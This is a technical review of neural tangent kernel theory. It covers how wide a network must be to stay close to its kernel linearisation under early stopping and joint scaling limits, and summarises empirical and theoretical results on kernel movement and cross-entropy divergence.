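The early-stopping theorem requires only that the width be "sufficiently large" for the given $n$. A diagonal argument turns this requirement into a schedule for increasing width with $n$. For each $n$, choose $M(n)$ so that every network of width at least $M(n)$ has a test error within $1/n$ of the kernel's, with probability at least $1-1/n$. Setting the width to $m(n)=M(n)$ then gives a joint limit with the same test error as the iterated limit.

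The argument gives no upper bound on $M(n)$. For example, an error of $\min(1,2^n/m)$ vanishes as $m$ grows for each fixed $n$, so its width-first limit is zero. But if $m$ grows only polynomially in $n$, even as $n^{100}$, the error tends to 1. Lai, Yu and colleagues rule out such behaviour for residual networks when $\lambda_{\min}$ shrinks only polynomially in $n$. They show that a width polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_{\min}$, the size of the labels and the inverse tolerance is sufficient, but they do not give the polynomial's degree.

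For one-dimensional inputs we can estimate the degree, because $\lambda_{\min}$ is proportional to the smallest gap between inputs. Lai and colleagues prove this by comparing their kernel with simpler ones of the form $c-|x-x'|/\pi$. The inverse matrices of these simpler kernels have entries of about one over the gap between neighbouring inputs. Equally spaced inputs give the $1/n$ mentioned earlier. For independent uniform inputs, which are closer to what the early-stopping theorem assumes, the smallest gap and $\lambda_{\min}$ are both typically of order $1/n^2$.

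Let $\Delta$ be the largest kernel error over all inputs and times, and let the labels have size of order one. The matrix error on the training set is at most $n\Delta$, and the earlier bound for new inputs gives a gap of order $n^2\Delta/\lambda_{\min}^2$. (The published proof drops a factor of $n^2$ from an integral at this point, which is harmless when $n$ is fixed.) The kernel error also depends on $n$. Each neuron moves by up to order $n/(\lambda_{\min}\sqrt m)$, and the share of neurons that can switch is of the same order, so $\Delta$ is too. Putting these together, and ignoring logarithms, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires

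$$m\gtrsim\frac{n^6}{\lambda_{\min}^6\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

At a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, this width is $n^{12}$ for equally spaced inputs and $n^{18}$ for random ones. To preserve the early-stopped rate, $\varepsilon$ must also shrink like $n^{-1/3}$, the square root of the excess risk. For 1,000 random inputs, the width is then $10^{56}$.

Almost all of this width is needed only to follow the network to the end of training, which early stopping makes unnecessary. Up to time $t$, a neuron moves by at most order $t/\sqrt m$ regardless of $\lambda_{\min}$, so the kernel error is also of that order. The Grönwall-type bound for early stopping multiplies this error by $t^2$, which gives a gap of order $t^3/\sqrt m$. At $t=n^{2/3}$, the gap falls below $n^{-1/3}$ once $m$ exceeds $n^{14/3}$, or $10^{14}$ for 1,000 samples. That is still an impractical number of neurons, but it is smaller by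 a factor of $10^{42}$ and follows from a two-line argument.

### Explicit neuron counts

Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, obtained a much better schedule for two-layer networks with smooth activations. Discrete gradient descent trains all their parameters from a symmetric start. Two numbers describe the learning problem. One, $s$, measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and the kernel can represent the target when $s\ge1/2$. The other, $q$, describes the spectrum, whose $j$-th eigenvalue falls at least as fast as $j^{-1/q}$. If $2s+q>1$, the network reaches the optimal excess risk, of order $n^{-2s/(2s+q)}$, after

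$$T=n^{1/(2s+q)}$$

steps. When $s\ge1/2$, a width of order $T^{2s}$ is sufficient, apart from logarithms and a power of $d$. For rougher targets it is $T^{3-4s}$.

These widths are small because the weights hardly move. The root excess risk is at most of order

$$\frac{B^3}{\sqrt m}+T^{-s},$$

where $B$ bounds the distance between the weights and their initial values. If the kernel can represent the target, $B$ grows only like $\log T$. The curvature error then drops below the statistical error once $m$ passes $T^{2s}$, up to logarithms. The proof never has to bound the distance between the network and the limiting kernel's prediction directly. Both end up close to the target, and for the test error that is enough.

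The standard case from earlier has $s=1/2$ and $q=1$, so the number of steps and the width are both of order $\sqrt n$. An earlier analysis of stochastic gradient descent in this setting needed exponentially many neurons. Zhou and colleagues, whose result also covers deep networks, need $n^{5/2}$. Comparing powers of $n$ alone understates the width needed in the $\sqrt n$ result, because the full condition also contains the factor $d^5\log^4T$. For 1,000 samples in five dimensions, $\sqrt n$ is about 32, but this factor raises the width to about 14 million before constants.

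If the eigenvalues fall like $1/j^2$, as in the one-dimensional example, then $q=1/2$, and the theorem gives the same stopping time and rate that Lai and colleagues found, with a width of order $n^{2/3}$. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, so the ReLU's kink may account for part of the gap between $n^{2/3}$ and $n^{14/3}$.

Ji and colleagues study ReLU networks for binary classification with the logistic loss. They assume bounded inputs but allow any kind of label noise. They compare the network with an infinitely wide random-feature model, fixed in advance and chosen to approximate the true label probabilities, so they don't have to follow a kernel trajectory. To come within order $\varepsilon$ of the best possible risk, they use at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and $1/(8\varepsilon)$ steps. A width of $1/\varepsilon^8$ is enough if one knows how far the weights should travel before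 stopping, and $1/\varepsilon^{40/3}$ is enough otherwise. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, these widths are 100 million and about 20 trillion neurons. These figures treat the size of the comparison model as a constant, but for a complicated distribution it may have to grow at an unknown rate as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. When a comparison model of modest size predicts almost perfectly, a width equal to the eighth power of its size is enough for any $\varepsilon$.

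Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, mostly avoid the limiting kernel. They consider smooth activations and targets with bounded slope on the sphere. Their argument resembles the analysis of nearest-neighbour prediction. A wide trained network fits the labels and changes slowly with its input, so it must be close to the target near every training point. Without label noise, the network can train to convergence, and its excess risk falls like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, the optimal rate for such targets.

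They require a width of order $1/(\lambda_0^4\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the scale of the initial weights and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0/n$. For inputs that are well spread over the sphere, $\lambda_0$ is at least of order $d/n$, which gives a factor of $n^4$ in the width at fixed $d$. With noisy labels, they also assume that the kernel can represent the target, and they stop within about $n^{1/3}$ steps. They shrink $\nu^2$ like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ as well, which raises the width further. Their stopping rule depends on the smoothness of the target, which is unknown in practice. They suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop, but do not analyse this method.

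Later work has mostly relaxed assumptions or improved the rate. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Yang and Li, 2024) changes the algorithm by multiplying each gradient by a fixed matrix, computed from the initial network and an extra sample of inputs. This replaces the kernel with one that has the same eigenfunctions but faster-decaying eigenvalues, which suits targets that consist mainly of the leading eigenfunctions. In five dimensions, with the mildest version of their assumption, the excess risk falls like $n^{-0.79}$, compared with $n^{-0.56}$ for ordinary gradient descent on the larger class of targets that the original kernel can represent. A width of about $n^{9.9}$ is sufficient. Yang and Li also list a 2025 result by Yang that extends the ordinary rate from uniform inputs to any distribution on the sphere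 whose eigenvalues decay at the same speed.

| Analysis | Network and target | Excess risk | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Mücke | smooth, two layers, standard case | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{1/2}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | smooth, deep, standard case | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{5/2}$ |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári | smooth, two layers, bounded slope, no noise | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | $n^4$ |
| Ji and colleagues | ReLU, logistic loss, fixed comparison model | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^4$ or $n^{20/3}$ |
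| Yang and Li | ReLU, preconditioned, $d=5$ | $n^{-0.79}$ | $n^{9.9}$ |

The table omits constants, logarithms and powers of $d$. The rows concern different targets and losses, so the widths do not rank the methods.

With $d$ fixed and $m$ of order $\sqrt n$, the network in the first row has far fewer weights than samples for large $n$. It could not fit noisy labels however long it was trained, and its training error tends to the noise level instead of zero. Its test error still falls at the same rate as that of the infinitely wide network, because early stopping achieves this rate without fitting the noise.

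## Letting width, sample size and input dimension grow together

When the width $m$, the sample size $n$ and the input dimension $d$ all grow, the constants in a theorem for a fixed training set are no longer constant, and the relative growth rates of the three quantities matter. The most useful single number is the load $\rho=n/(md)$, the number of samples per first-layer weight. If the load is small, a linearised network can fit its labels and predicts about as well as the infinite-width kernel method. Existing proofs that the real network stays close to its linearisation require more width than this. If the load stays fixed while the network grows, the weights can leave the lazy regime even under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling.

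### A condition in three variables

In *Deep learning*, Bartlett and colleagues apply their theorem for smooth models to the two-layer network with Gaussian inputs. Each coordinate has variance one, so an input has length about $\sqrt d$ instead of one. The labels are of order one, and the activation has bounded first and second derivatives. Suppose $md$ is at least a constant times $n\log n$, and $n$ lies between $d$ and a fixed power of $d$ whose exponent depends on the activation. Then, with probability exponentially close to one in $n$, the quantities in the theorem have the following orders.

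| Quantity | Order |
|---|---|
| Initial residual $\lVert r_0\rVert$ | $(1+\alpha)\sqrt n$, or $\sqrt n$ with the paired initialisation |
| Smallest singular value $s_{\min}$ of the Jacobian | at least $\alpha\sqrt d$ |
| Largest singular value $s_{\max}$ | at most $\alpha\sqrt n$ |
| Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ of the Jacobian | at most $\alpha\sqrt{dn/m}$ |
| Size $D$ of the gradient, averaged over new inputs | at most $\alpha$ |
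| Lipschitz constant $\Lambda'$ of that gradient | at most $\alpha\sqrt{d/m}$ |

For inputs of length at most one, $\Lambda$ was at most of order $\alpha\sqrt{n/m}$. Inputs of length $\sqrt d$ raise this bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$ rather than $d$, because they point in many directions. The $n$ inner products $\langle\delta_j,x_i\rangle$ with a neuron's movement $\delta_j$ therefore form a vector of length at most of order $\sqrt n\,\|\delta_j\|$. The estimate for $s_{\min}$ means that the rows of the Jacobian, each of length about $\alpha\sqrt d$, are far from linearly dependent. This requires a sufficiently nonlinear activation, since with a linear activation the rows would span at most $d$ dimensions.

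The network stays lazy if $\Lambda\|r_0\|<s_{\min}^2/4$. Substituting the estimates turns this into

$$\alpha(1+\alpha)\,n\sqrt{\frac dm}\lesssim\alpha^2d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \bar\alpha\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{md}},$$

where $\bar\alpha=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With the paired initialisation the factor $1+\alpha$ disappears and $\bar\alpha=\alpha$. Under this condition the loss decays at all times at least as fast as $e^{-c\alpha^2dt/n}$, for some constant $c$.

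For new inputs, the same theorem bounds the root-mean-square gap between the network and its linearisation by

$$\Big(\frac{4\Lambda'}{s_{\min}^2}+\frac{180\,D\Lambda s_{\max}^2}{s_{\min}^5}\Big)\|r_0\|^2 .$$

The first term covers the curvature of the network at the new input. The second covers the difference between the weights that the two models learn. Another substitution gives, up to constants,

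$$\frac{\alpha}{\bar\alpha^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{md}}+\sqrt{\frac{n^5}{md^4}}\right).$$

The published theorem has $1/\bar\alpha^2$ in front of the second square root, which agrees with this calculation only at $\alpha=1$. The prefactor is $1/\alpha$ with pairing, so a large output scale makes the gap small even when $md$ barely exceeds $n\log n$. Without pairing, the prefactor is $(1+\alpha)^2/\alpha$, which is smallest at $\alpha=1$.

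### Fast training before a small gap

Take 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, use the paired initialisation with $\alpha=1$, and set every constant to one.

| | $m=10^6$ | $m=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{n^2/(md)}$, which must be at most 1 for fast training | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Bound on the gap at new inputs | 3.3 | 0.10 |

With a million neurons, the condition for fast training is easily met, and the loss falls by a factor of $e$ every ten units of time. But the bound on the gap between the two functions is 3.3, which is too large to be informative when both fit labels of size one. Reducing the bound to 0.10 takes a billion neurons. Nearly all of the bound comes from the second square root, which is $(n/d)^{3/2}$ times the first, or about 32 times here.

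In this example, $md$ reaches $n\log n$ at 69 neurons, fast training is guaranteed from 10,000, and the bound on the gap falls to about 1 at 10 million. Between 10,000 and 10 million neurons, the network provably fits its labels exponentially fast, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it learns roughly the same function as its linearisation. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect the requirement $m\gg n^5/d^4$ to be tight. If $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, this requirement and the one for fast training both become $m\gg n$.

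### How wide the linearised network must be

The bound above concerns kernel movement. Controlling the error from the random initial kernel requires much less width. Earlier results show that the spectrum of $K_0$ is close to that of $K_\infty$ once $md$ exceeds $n$ by a polylogarithmic factor. This alone is not enough to control the test error, because predictions at a new input $x$ also use the row $K_0(x,X)$, and their mean square involves the averages of $K_0(x_i,x)K_0(x,x_l)$ over $x$.

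Misiakiewicz and Montanari treat these averages for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. They show that the test error of the finite linearised network differs from that of infinite-width kernel regression by at most

$$C\,\big(\mathbb E f_*(x)^2+\tau^2\big)\sqrt{\frac{n}{md}},$$

apart from logarithms, where $f_*$ is the target and $\tau^2$ the variance of the label noise. The result holds for regression with any ridge penalty, including none, which is where gradient descent ends when it starts from zero output. For larger samples it requires $n$ to stay away from exact powers of $d$, a restriction they believe comes from the proof.

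In the example with a million neurons, $\sqrt{n/(md)}$ is 0.003. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linearised network's test error therefore differs from its infinite-width value by at most about 0.3 per cent of the mean squared label. At this width, the bound on the distance between the real network and its linearisation is still useless. Simulations of the linearised network in 20 dimensions fit the theorem. The training error vanished once $md$ reached $n$, and the test error settled at the infinite-width value when $md/n$ was large.

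In the infinite-width limit, the theory also predicts that the kernel method learns the best degree-$\ell$ polynomial approximation to the target, and almost nothing else, when $n$ lies well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$. On the training set, the higher-degree part of the kernel acts like a multiple of the identity matrix and so has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Fitting noisy labels exactly therefore does much less harm than it did for the one-dimensional kernel of the previous section.

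If training changes only the output weights, the model has $m$ adjustable weights instead of $md$. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that, when $m$, $n$ and the powers of $d$ are well separated, its test error is the larger of the error at infinite width with $n$ samples and the error with $m$ neurons and unlimited samples. When $m$ is close to $n$ and there is little or no ridge penalty, the error peaks because the nearly square matrix of neuron outputs is badly conditioned.

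For example, a network might have 3,000 neurons and 30,000 training samples in 100 dimensions. A polynomial of degree two on the sphere then has 5,150 coefficients. A model that trains only its 3,000 output weights has too few to represent all these polynomials, so the theory predicts that it learns only the linear part of the target. The linearised network that trains its first-layer weights has 300,000 of them, enough to learn the quadratic part too.

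### Spectra when width is proportional to sample size

The tangent kernel of a deep network, or of a two-layer network that also trains its output weights, has several parts, and some need more width than others. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, study networks of any fixed depth whose hidden layers all have width proportional to $n$. The inputs have length close to one and are nearly orthogonal, which is typical of independent random inputs when $d$ is at least of order $n$. As $n$ grows, the eigenvalue distribution of $K_0$ converges to a deterministic limit, which generally differs from the limit obtained by sending width to infinity first.

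The difference arises even though every entry of $K_0$ converges. The errors in the entries have size about $1/\sqrt m$, and an $n\times n$ matrix of independent errors of that size has operator norm of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, which does not vanish when $m$ is proportional to $n$.

For a two-layer network, the eigenvalue distribution of $K_0$ is asymptotically that of

$$(a-b^2)\,I+b^2G+\Phi,\qquad \Phi_{il}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sigma(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x_l\rangle).$$

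Here $G$ contains the inner products of the inputs, and $a$ and $b$ are the averages of $\sigma'^2$ and $\sigma'$ over a standard Gaussian. The first two terms come from training the first layer. They do not depend on the random weights and match the infinite-width limit. This agrees with the threshold $md\gg n$, since the load tends to zero here. All the remaining randomness is in $\Phi$, which comes from the $m$ output weights.

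For example, with a linear activation and exactly orthonormal inputs, every eigenvalue equals 2 at infinite width. With twice as many neurons as samples, the eigenvalues range from 1.09 to 3.91, following the Marchenko–Pastur law for random covariance matrices. The slowest direction therefore learns at a little over half the limiting rate and the fastest at nearly twice that rate. With 100 times as many neurons as samples, the range is 1.81 to 2.21. Each additional layer in a deeper network adds noise of the same kind.

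Fan and Wang checked their formulas on untrained networks with five hidden layers. The predictions closely matched the spectra for 3,000 Gaussian inputs at width 6,000. They also matched for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at width 10,000 after Fan and Wang removed the ten strongest principal components from the images. Without that step, the predicted tangent kernel spectrum was inaccurate, so the theory is sensitive to the few strong directions that real images share.

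They then trained a network with three hidden layers of width 800 on 1,000 inputs labelled by a single neuron. The bulk of the kernel's spectrum widened, and a few large eigenvalues separated from it. The matrix of inner products between the last hidden layer's outputs changed in the same way, and its two leading eigenvectors accounted for 96 per cent of the variance of the labels, which shows that the kernel had adapted to the task. Fan and Wang used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step, so the experiment does not show how much the kernel would change under plain gradient descent at the same width.

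### Sample size and dimension first, width second

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyze the training dynamics. They first send $n$ and $d$ to infinity with $n/d$ and the width $m$ fixed, and then send $m$ to infinity with the load $\rho=n/(md)$ fixed. This reverses the width-first order. Bartlett and colleagues' sufficient condition, $md\gtrsim n^2$, is equivalent to $\rho n\lesssim1$, so it fails here because $\rho$ is fixed while $n$ goes to infinity.

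The network is $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_j a_j\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$, with unit vectors $w_j$ and trainable output weights $a_j$ that all start at the same value $a$. Lazy initialisation sets $a=\gamma_0\sqrt m$, which gives the usual prefactor $1/\sqrt m$ with output scale $\gamma_0$. Mean-field initialisation keeps $a$ fixed as the width $m$ grows. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are either pure noise or a function of the input along one unknown direction $u$ plus noise, $y=\varphi(\langle u,x\rangle)+\varepsilon$.

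They use dynamical mean field theory, a method physicists developed for disordered materials such as spin glasses. It replaces the path of all $md$ weights with a few functions of time: the inner products $\langle w_i(t),w_j(t')\rangle$ between neurons at two times, the alignment of each neuron with $u$, and the output weights. As $n$ and $d$ grow, these quantities stop being random and satisfy a closed set of equations. The equations involve earlier times as well as the present, because gradient flow reuses the same examples and the current weights already depend on them. All neurons start out statistically alike, so they have the same equations. For a single direction $u$, this leaves only four functions, with the width as a parameter.

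To solve these equations for large $m$, Montanari and Urbani treat the error $y_i-f(x_i;\theta)$ on a random example as a Gaussian process in the weights, with the same mean and covariance as the true error. The loss is still non-convex under this approximation. They then integrate the equations numerically and expand them for large $m$, but do not prove the results. Simulations of real two-layer networks, trained with stochastic gradients, agreed well with the predictions.

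### Three time scales under lazy initialisation

With lazy initialisation, training separates into stages whose lengths depend on the width.

| Time | First-layer weights | Output weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order $1/m$ | move by about $1/\sqrt m$ | constant | falls | falls equally |
| order $1$ | move by order one | constant | falls further | constant |
| order $m$ | keep adjusting | grow | falls to zero | rises |

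One unit of their time equals $n/d=\rho m$ units in the gradient flow of the earlier sections, so in the earlier units the stages last for times of order $\rho$, $n/d$ and $mn/d$. The first two match the time scales set by the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. For these inputs, about $d$ eigenvalues are of order $n$. They belong to linear functions of the input, which gradient flow learns in a time of order one. The smallest eigenvalues are of order $d$, and fitting the labels along their directions takes a time of order $n/d$, as in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

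The first stage follows the linearised theory, and by its end the network has learned the linear part of the target. In the second stage the linearisation breaks down, because each neuron turns by an angle that does not shrink with width. This is consistent with the earlier bound on weight movement, which allows a typical neuron to move by a multiple of $\sqrt\rho$, a distance that does not depend on width at a fixed load. The bound also suggests that a small load might be enough for linearisation, in which case the stronger condition $md\gtrsim n^2$ would be an artefact of the proof.

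All this movement is at right angles to $u$, so the network fits noise and learns nothing new about the target. The test error, half the mean squared error, stays at

$$\tfrac12\big(\tau^2+V_\varphi+\gamma_0^2V_\sigma\big),$$

where $V_\varphi$ and $V_\sigma$ are the variances of the nonlinear parts of the target and the activation for Gaussian inputs. The last term is the part of the random initial output that the network has not removed. In one of their examples the target is itself a single neuron with the network's activation, $V_\varphi=V_\sigma=1/6$ and $\tau=0.3$. The formula gives $0.128+0.083\gamma_0^2$, while the best possible error is 0.045.

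Whether the second stage ends with zero training error depends on $\gamma_0$. The neurons have unit length, so the output weights limit how well the network can fit noise. A classical bound by Bartlett says that the network can fit pure noise of standard deviation $\tau$ only if

$$\frac1m\sum_j|a_j|\;\ge\;\frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\frac nd}=\frac{\tau\sqrt\rho}{L}\,\sqrt m ,$$

where $L$ depends only on the activation. The output weights must therefore be of order $\sqrt m$. For loads below 1, the mean field theory predicts a sharp threshold for the ratio $\gamma=a/\sqrt m$ at which gradient flow starts to succeed. Above it the training error goes to zero during the second stage. Below it, with the output weights held fixed, the error levels off at a positive value. The linearised network has no such threshold, since nothing in it limits how far the weights can move.

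If $\gamma_0$ is below the threshold and the output weights can change, the third stage begins. The output weights grow slowly until $\gamma$ comes close to the threshold and the network fits every label. The other quantities adjust so quickly that at each moment the training error is about what it would be with $\gamma$ frozen at its current value. Whether this holds exactly in the limit is open. The test error rises because a larger $\gamma$ replaces $\gamma_0$ in the formula above.

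### The contrast with mean-field initialisation

With mean-field initialisation, the same network at the same load learns the target direction $u$ before it overfits. In times of order one, the neurons turn towards $u$ and the training and test errors fall together, approaching the noise level of 0.045 in the example above. The output weights then drift upwards at a rate of about $1/m$, and after a time of order $m$ they begin to grow towards the order of $\sqrt m$ needed to fit the noise. The training error goes to zero, the neurons' alignment with $u$ falls to about $1/\sqrt m$, and the test error rises, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. At a fixed load, wider networks therefore start to overfit later.

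They prove part of this without the Gaussian approximation. For bounded, Lipschitz activations, the difference between test and training error is at most of order $(1+t)^2/\sqrt m$, so overfitting cannot begin before a time of about $m^{1/4}$. For smoother activations, the network also follows the infinite-width equations up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$, with an error of order $m^{\epsilon}(m^{-1/2}+d^{-1/2})$ for any $\epsilon>0$. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 neurons these results rule out overfitting until time 10 and guarantee that the network stays close to the infinite-width equations until time 2. The mean field theory predicts that overfitting starts much later, at a time of order 10,000.

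### Networks of fixed width

In *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Han and Imaizumi (2025) instead keep width and depth fixed while the sample size $n$ and input dimension $d$ grow in proportion. They argue that this is closer to practice. For example, the image classifier ResNet-152 has layers of width up to 2,048 but was trained on 1.3 million images with about 150,000 input values each.

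The labels again depend on one unknown direction. The input coordinates are independent but need not be Gaussian, and the activations are smooth, which excludes the ReLU. Training is ordinary gradient descent with a step size that does not shrink as $n$ grows. At each step, the weights in the deeper layers are close to deterministic matrices, while the first-layer weights remain random with a known distribution. A recursion called state evolution computes these matrices and this distribution from their values at earlier steps. It starts from the actual initial weights, so two random seeds can lead to different predictions.

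The recursion also distinguishes training error from test error. On a new example, the weighted sums entering the first hidden layer are approximately Gaussian. On a training example, they are the same kind of Gaussian variable minus a correction for every earlier step, because the example has already influenced the weights. This correction causes the difference between the two errors. Han and Imaizumi use the theory to estimate the test error at every step from the training data alone, which could help decide when to stop training.

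After training, the network behaves like a fixed nonlinear function of a few projections of the input plus Gaussian noise. The projection directions combine the true direction with the initial weights. The theory describes a network of a given width directly, so it doesn't need to bound the gap to an infinite-width limit. But it does not yet explain how the errors change with width, and Han and Imaizumi leave the effect of width, depth and training time on their formulas to future work.

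### Infinitely many samples

In the extreme case, the sample size is infinite while the width stays finite. The training loss is then an average over the whole input distribution, so there is no finite-sample error, and the load is infinite. The usual argument for lazy training fails because it needs a positive rate $\lambda_{\min}/n$. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at most its average diagonal entry, so $\lambda_{\min}/n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n$. In the limit, the kernel becomes an operator on functions. Its infinitely many eigenvalues have a finite sum, so they tend to zero.

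*Approximation Results for Gradient Flow Trained Neural Networks* (Welper, 2024) uses smoothness in place of a positive lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues. Let $r_t$ be the network's output minus the target, as a function on the unit sphere, and let $\|r\|_s$ be the Sobolev norm that multiplies the component of frequency $k$ by about $k^s$. A positive $s$ gives high frequencies more weight, a negative $s$ gives them less, and $s=0$ gives the ordinary root-mean-square size. The argument requires the kernel operator $H$ to satisfy $\langle r,Hr\rangle\ge c\,\|r\|_{-\beta}^2$ for some $\beta>0$, which limits how fast its eigenvalues can decay with frequency. It also requires $\|r_t\|_s$ to stay below some bound $M$ for a positive $s$.

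For the limiting kernel, these two facts give a rate. An interpolation inequality between Sobolev norms turns the first into a bound in terms of the ordinary norm:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r_t\|^2=-2\langle r_t,Hr_t\rangle\le-2c\,\|r_t\|_{-\beta}^2\le-2c\,M^{-2\beta/s}\,\|r_t\|^{2+2\beta/s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|r_t\|^2\le M^2\Big(\frac{2c\beta t}{s}\Big)^{-s/\beta}.$$

The error now falls as a power of time instead of exponentially. With $s=1/2$ and $\beta=3/2$, halving the error can require training for up to 64 times as long. If the target is not smooth enough for such an $M$ to exist, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

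A finite network has a slightly different kernel, which stops the guaranteed decay at a positive error. Welper bounds that error for deep networks of width $m$ under gradient flow. The exponent of $m$ depends on $\beta$ and on $s$, which must be below $1/2$. For $s$ close to $1/2$, the error bound falls roughly like $m^{-1/(24\beta-8)}$. With $\beta=3/2$ this is $m^{-1/28}$, so halving the bound takes about 270 million times the width. Classical approximation methods would suggest a rate of $m^{-s/d}$, or about $m^{-1/6}$ in three dimensions, so halving the error would take only 64 times the width. Welper attributes the slower rate to the spare weights required for the optimisation argument, and notes that real networks may do better than the bound.

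The proof has to control the network's smoothness throughout training as well as its error, so Welper trains only the weight matrix before the output layer and leaves all the other weights at their random initial values. Welper also assumes the lower bound on $H$. This bound is known for the ReLU, but the theorem requires smoother activations, for which Welper gives only numerical evidence.

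## Measured agreement, and when it fails

The theorems require widths ranging from millions of neurons to more than any computer could store, yet networks a few thousand neurons wide often follow their linearisation closely. Lee and colleagues showed this in 2019 for squared error, small learning rates and moderate depth. Under other conditions the agreement can fail. Some failures occur because an assumption of the theory doesn't hold, while others only show that its constants are large.

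### The experiments of 2019

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After $2^{17}$ steps at learning rate 1, they measured how much the kernel had changed relative to its initial size. Their theorem bounds this change by order $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the network's width, but the measured change fell at a rate closer to $1/m$.

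The weights changed as the theory predicts. Relative to their initial size, the first and last layers changed by about $1/\sqrt m$ and the layers in between by about $1/m$. The total distance moved does not grow with width in either case. The relative changes differ because a matrix between two hidden layers has $m^2$ entries and a norm of order $m$, while the first and last layers have norms of order $\sqrt m$.

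The other experiments compared whole training runs. In the convolutional networks, the number of channels serves as the width. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Data and training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tanh networks, 3 hidden layers of width 8,192 | 128 examples, full batch | mean and variance predicted from $K_\infty$ |
| ReLU, 5 hidden layers of width 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images of two classes, full batch | predictions from $K_0$ and from $K_\infty$ |
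| Convolutional tanh, 3 hidden layers of 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images of two classes, full batch with momentum | own linearisation |
| Wide residual network, 1,024 channels | all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, batches of 8 with momentum | own linearisation |

Agreement was close in all four. Lee and colleagues tracked the outputs of the 100 networks along a line between two training inputs of different classes. The mean output and the band of two standard deviations around it matched the Gaussian process prediction throughout training. With 100 networks, a standard deviation can be estimated only to within about 7 per cent, so this test could not have detected a smaller discrepancy. The later Wasserstein experiment used 10,000 networks per width and was about ten times as precise.

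The residual network is the most realistic case, but the experiment tests only whether the kernel's movement during training mattered, not how far $K_0$ was from $K_\infty$. With 50,000 images and ten outputs, $K_0$ would have 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries, so Lee and colleagues trained the linearised network directly instead of evaluating the exact solution. The result shows that the kernel's movement mattered little.

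In further runs they varied the width, the depth and the number of training examples (from 32 to 4,096). The final gap between the network and its linearisation shrank as the width grew and increased with the size of the dataset. They concluded that a larger model can offset a larger dataset. This is consistent with their theorem, whose constants can depend on the dataset size $n$. The experiments do not establish how quickly width must grow with $n$, so they neither confirm nor refute the powers $n^3$ and $n^6$ in the earlier bounds.

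### Why a network's own kernel predicts it better

For the networks of width 2,048, predictions from the network's own kernel $K_0$ were more accurate than predictions from $K_\infty$. Using $K_0$ leaves out only the kernel's movement, which is of order $1/m$, while using $K_\infty$ also leaves out the effect of the random draw of the weights, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$. If the constants in these two terms were equal, $K_0$ would be about 45 times as accurate at this width, and its advantage would grow as $\sqrt m$.

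The theorem's bound on kernel movement is too weak to explain this advantage, which depends on the cancellation between positive and negative output weights described earlier.

$K_\infty$ is the more useful kernel for the average over many networks, because the random errors in the individual kernels largely cancel. Lee and colleagues found that, at initialisation, averaging the kernels of more random networks brought the result closer to $K_\infty$.

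### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. For two classes and a network output $f$, the loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ if its label is 1 and $\ln(1+e^{f})$ if its label is 0. Squared error gives the output a finite target, but cross-entropy approaches zero only as the output goes to plus or minus infinity, so the weights never reach a point where the loss is zero.

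Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that this rules out a bound that is uniform in time. For deep ReLU networks of any finite width, some kernel entry eventually differs from its limit by at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{2n^2}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the kernel stayed close enough to $K_\infty$ that its smallest eigenvalue never fell below some $C>0$. The loss would then fall at a rate of at least $C$ times the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. The loss would therefore go to zero, and every training output would go to infinity. In these networks, unbounded outputs make some kernel entries unbounded too, so the kernel could not have stayed close to its limit.

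The guaranteed deviation is tiny (0.000017 with $\lambda_{\min}=1/3$ and 100 examples), but it does not shrink with width, so the kernel does not converge uniformly in time. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel goes to infinity.

A network simple enough to solve shows how long the failure can take. It has a single input, equal to 1, and trains both of its layers:

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m u_jv_j,\qquad \lambda=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(u_j^2+v_j^2).$$

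Its kernel is the single number $\lambda$, which starts near 2 if the weights are standard Gaussian. With label 1, gradient flow on cross-entropy gives

$$\dot f=\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{f}},\qquad \dot\lambda=\frac{4f}{m\,(1+e^{f})},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^2=\lambda_0^2+\frac4m\big(f^2-f_0^2\big).$$

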